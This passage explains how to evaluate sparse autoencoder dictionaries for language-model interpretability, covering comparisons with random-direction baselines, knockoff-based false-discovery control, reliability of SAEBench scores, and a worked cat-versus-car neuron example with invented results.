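- For interpretability, one language model describes what activates a latent, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate it. Guessing scores 0.5.
- For probing, a simple classifier tries to identify a concept, such as a person's profession, from one latent or a few.
- For causal editing, researchers transfer latent values from, say, "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

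The best restricted versions came remarkably close, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. However, no single version matched the trained autoencoder on everything. These are the results for BatchTopK in a middle layer:

| Score | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
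|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The version with directions kept near their random start did best at editing, but training could still change those directions a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to a given feature, and training could raise that to about 0.6. This explains only part of the result, because the editing score was still 0.68 with a limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3.

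Interpretability and probing scores also depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. Fixing the output directions leaves the encoder free to learn, so the control with a random encoder is more relevant. In that control, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, while the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. The interpretability test can therefore distinguish a trained encoder from a random one, but it can't show that the output directions are right.

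Trained dictionaries do beat restricted versions on some tests. Across two models and three layers, they explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and they won 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With five latents, even the best restricted versions scored 3 to 8% lower. The editing test was informative mainly in the layer shown above, because every version scored close to 0.5 in the other two.

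Trained dictionaries had their clearest advantage on the task about Mary and John, where changing a few latents had to switch the model's answer to another name. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that a dictionary with fixed random directions did markedly worse there. A demanding edit on a specific task is therefore better evidence that a direction is the network's own than a high interpretability score is, and the same edit should also be run with a restricted dictionary for comparison.

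### Fake latents as a check on luck

A researcher who searches a dictionary for a latent related to cats may find one that only seems related by chance. Among 512 latents with no connection to cats, about 26 would pass a 5% significance test. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) limits such false discoveries with knockoffs, which are fake copies of the latents.

Each fake has roughly the same average as the real latent and the same correlations with the other latents. Its construction never uses the labels, so it can't contain anything extra about them. A classifier then receives all the real and fake latents and learns to predict the label. For each latent, let

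W = size of the real latent's weight − size of the fake's weight

If a latent contributes nothing, its fake is as likely to get the larger weight as it is, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. To aim for at most 10% false discoveries on average, the researcher picks the smallest threshold t for which

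(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of an autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small language model, on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The threshold was 0.158, which selected 129 latents. The rule could select that many only if at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or below.

The 10% guarantee assumes that the fakes match the real latents' distribution. Enkhbayar's fakes follow bell curves, but a latent is usually zero on many inputs and never negative, so the fit is poor and the true error rate could be higher. The paper also goes too far in treating the 383 unselected latents as noise. Some may contain information about sentiment that other latents also contain, and others may have effects too weak to detect in this sample.

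Selection shows that a latent helps predict a label, which supports the first of the four claims. But the network might never use that latent's direction when it judges a review.

### Which benchmark scores hold up

Published autoencoders usually come with benchmark scores, which a researcher may want to use to choose between them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six evaluations in SAEBench, the standard collection. Chanin repeated each evaluation with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and where possible compared them with the known features of an artificial model.

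The most reliable test was sae-probes, a version of the probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of five. The table shows the smallest difference between two single-run scores that is unlikely to be noise.

| Score | Smallest reliable difference | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.004 | Most reliable |
| Causal editing (combined score) | 0.004 | Steady, but no check against known features |
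| Interpretability | 0.016 | Steady, but no check against known features |
| Older probing test, one latent | 0.035 | Tracks known features, but noisier |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.031 | Avoid |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.083 | Avoid |

The last two scores measure what happens to classifiers when researchers switch off selected latents. When the test switched off 500 latents, both scores got worse as the autoencoders trained. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary for the artificial model, with exact directions and values. On spurious correlation removal, this dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. A researcher who chose a dictionary by this score could reject the correct one.

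Korznikov and colleagues used the older probing test for their frozen-dictionary results, so by these thresholds their 0.03 gap in probing scores (0.69 versus 0.72) could be noise in a single comparison. The 0.03 gap in interpretability is probably real. Both conclusions are rough because Chanin measured the noise on a different autoencoder.

Even reliable scores often fail to separate similar dictionaries. When Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly greater than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Probing accuracy can also approach its maximum before a dictionary closely matches the true directions. On the artificial model, a classifier allowed to use 16 latents identified single features with over 99% accuracy for nearly every trained dictionary, although the dictionaries'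 average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

A good score also applies to a dictionary as a whole. It can help a researcher choose an autoencoder, but the latent behind a particular reading still needs its own checks.

### A worked verdict

Suppose a language model reads "The kitten slept on the warm bonnet", and a neuron that responds to both cats and cars has an activation of 0.6. An autoencoder's "cat" latent is at 0.75, and its direction adds 0.8 to this neuron for each unit of strength, which accounts for the whole 0.6. The "car" latent is at zero. The researcher concludes that the cat feature produced the activation and runs five checks, with these invented results:

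| Check | Result | If it had failed |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier finds cats in new texts from the activation vector | 97% correct, against 55% on an untrained copy of the network | No evidence that the network had learned to represent cats here |
| The latent is active when cats are present | Active in 94% of texts with cats and 1% of others, in news, fiction and forum posts | The latent's value couldn't count as a reading of "cat" |
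| The latent reappears in other training runs | Found in three of five runs, while the other two have separate latents for kittens and adult cats | No grounds for calling this direction the network's own |
| Changing a word changes the activation | 0.05 with "toolbox" for "kitten", and 0.58 with "sofa" for "bonnet" | The researcher couldn't credit the cat rather than the car |
| Removing the direction changes the output | "Purring" becomes much less likely as a later word, while removing a random direction of equal length has little effect | No evidence that the network uses this direction |

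The inactive car latent would have been weak evidence on its own. Replacing "bonnet" with "sofa" is a better test, because the activation barely changed when the car part was removed. The researcher should try several replacements, in case "sofa" happens to add as much to the neuron's activation as "bonnet" did.

The third check is the weak one because two of the five runs divided cats differently. The network may have one feature for cats, separate features for kittens and adult cats, or a small group of related directions. The researcher can reasonably say that the kitten, not the car, produced nearly all of the 0.6 and that the model uses this part of the activation, but can't yet say that the network has a single feature for "cat".
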